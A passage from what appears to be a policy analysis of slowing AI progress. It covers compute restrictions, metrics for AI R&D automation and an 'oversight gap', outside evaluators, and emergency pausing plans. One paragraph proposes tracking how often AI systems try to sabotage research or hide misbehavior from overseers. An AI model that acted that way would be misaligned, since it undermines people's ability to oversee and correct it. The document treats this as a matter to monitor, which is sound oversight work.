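The August data shows that restricting one model may do little to reduce a company's total training and experimentation. The company can still develop better methods using other models and apply them to the restricted model later. A waiting period has the same weakness, because it bars the newest model from research but lets the company use its chips for research with older ones.

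The restriction still achieved OpenAI's aim of keeping a potentially dangerous model out of insecure environments, even though the chips stayed in use. The 85% offset may also overstate how much of the lost progress was recovered, since experiments on weaker models may teach researchers less about the frontier. The comparison covers one company and a single week, and some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and that staff described finding other uses for the chips.

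In July, by contrast, shutting down a service that many projects shared sharply reduced computing power for reinforcement learning, because teams could not switch to another model. A limit meant to slow a whole company would therefore have to cover shared resources, such as total research computing, or specify how the freed chips may be used. OpenAI similarly says that discussions about pacing should include the best use of restricted computing power. One option would be to use it for safety experiments.

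### Measuring automated research

A company that plans to slow down late needs a way to tell when that point has come. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that track how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table shows how some of these metrics would probably change if algorithmic progress doubled from its usual rate of threefold a year.

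| Metric | Likely effect of a doubling | Timing | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Falls 89% a year instead of 67% | Within months, if the company tests often | The company first, outsiders much later |
| Researchers' use of time | Less routine work, more directing and checking of AI | Early, but ambiguous | The company |
| Distribution of computing power | More goes to running AI for internal research | Early, possibly before the doubling | The company, governments if it reports, outsiders roughly |
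| Computing power's share of research spending | Rises | Slow and easy to misread | The company, governments if it reports |
| Staff estimates of their productivity | Rise | Immediate but biased | The company |
| Number of researchers | May fall | Probably late | The company, outsiders roughly |

Compute efficiency is the only one of these that measures the doubling directly. After three months, a company needs about 24% less compute to reach the same score at the usual pace, and 42% less at double that pace. Careful internal tests could detect that difference, but outside estimates are too imprecise to show it reliably even after a year.

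The share of spending that goes to computing power, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, is a weaker sign. In principle it rises as AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company buys more chips. A company that spends $3 billion on computing power and $1 billion on people has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its spending on computing power, the share rises to 86% even if AI has automated nothing more. The metric would work better alongside the distribution of computing power, which shows how many chips are running AI researchers and how many are training the next model.

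Records of how researchers spend their time are also hard to interpret on their own. But if a company knows both how much code its researchers write and how long they spend writing it, it can calculate how much faster coding has become. Researchers who write eight times as much code in a third of the time they used to spend coding are coding about 24 times as fast. Automatic time-tracking software could collect this data, though Chan and colleagues note that companies would have to address privacy concerns.

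Companies can easily survey their staff to compare teams. If capabilities researchers report a fourfold gain and safety researchers only a twofold one, safety work is probably falling behind. This comparison is more reliable than either figure, because it remains valid if both groups exaggerate by the same factor. It can also reveal the main danger of a fast crunch time, that safety work falls behind capabilities research, which an overall measure of progress would miss.

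A doubling is less dangerous if people still understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. To track it, companies could record how often AI-written work contains defects after different levels of review, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehavior. If AI took a larger part in important decisions while more defects got past review, a company would have reason to slow down even if progress had not doubled.

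The company's own staff would see most of these signs first. Outsiders can estimate headcount and some uses of computing power from public sources, but they would probably notice a doubling only after it affected released models. Even then, METR needed private data to judge how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay if they had ongoing access and permission to raise an alarm.

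Governments could also require confidential reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that officials might receive some metrics as industry-wide totals, to protect commercial secrets. But if one of five equally large companies doubled its use of AI for research, the industry total would rise by only 20%. Officials watching for a sudden acceleration need figures for each company, even if the public sees only totals. OpenAI already publishes usage data, and it supports a legal requirement for companies to publicly track progress toward self-improvement.

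The best early warning system would probably combine frequent internal tests of compute efficiency, records of how much computing power goes to AI researchers, and an outside evaluator who can see both. The tests would show whether progress had sped up, and the records would help explain why. The evaluator matters because a company racing its rivals has a reason to interpret ambiguous numbers in its own favor.

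### Plans that have to be ready first

The public may suddenly start paying attention after an accident or a report that AI has started to improve itself. If officials have no workable plan by then, they may adopt a bad one. Chan and colleagues warn that fast progress could push governments into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, although it could also build support for useful reforms.

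Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the pace of AI sooner or later, and argues that people should work out the mechanisms now. Many people say they favor "pacing", but the term has no settled meaning, so supporters can promise benefits that no policy would deliver and opponents can attack proposals that nobody has made. Leicht wants specialists to first distinguish the possible versions of pacing and the political interests behind each, then write bill text and enforcement rules. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also argues for early groundwork, warning that late coordination would either fail or rely on much worse mechanisms.

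The events of 2026 suggest that a draft law should specify which measurement starts a slowdown, who checks it, and what has to happen before normal work resumes. It should limit total computing power for capabilities research or direct the freed chips to safety work, because if only one model is banned, companies will mostly move the chips to other projects. Safety researchers should keep access to the best models under strict security, or much of the delay's value will be lost. The law should also let companies coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

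Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would preserve stronger state protections if Congress rushed through a weak bill, but companies might face different rules in different states.

An emergency plan also has to cover failure. Under Lifland's proposal, the United States would pause and try hard to reach an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, while the government tried to slow China down. Many people will reject the opening pause, but the plan at least covers what to do if China refuses an agreement. Governments could rehearse a plan like this, including the awkward decision that negotiations have failed.
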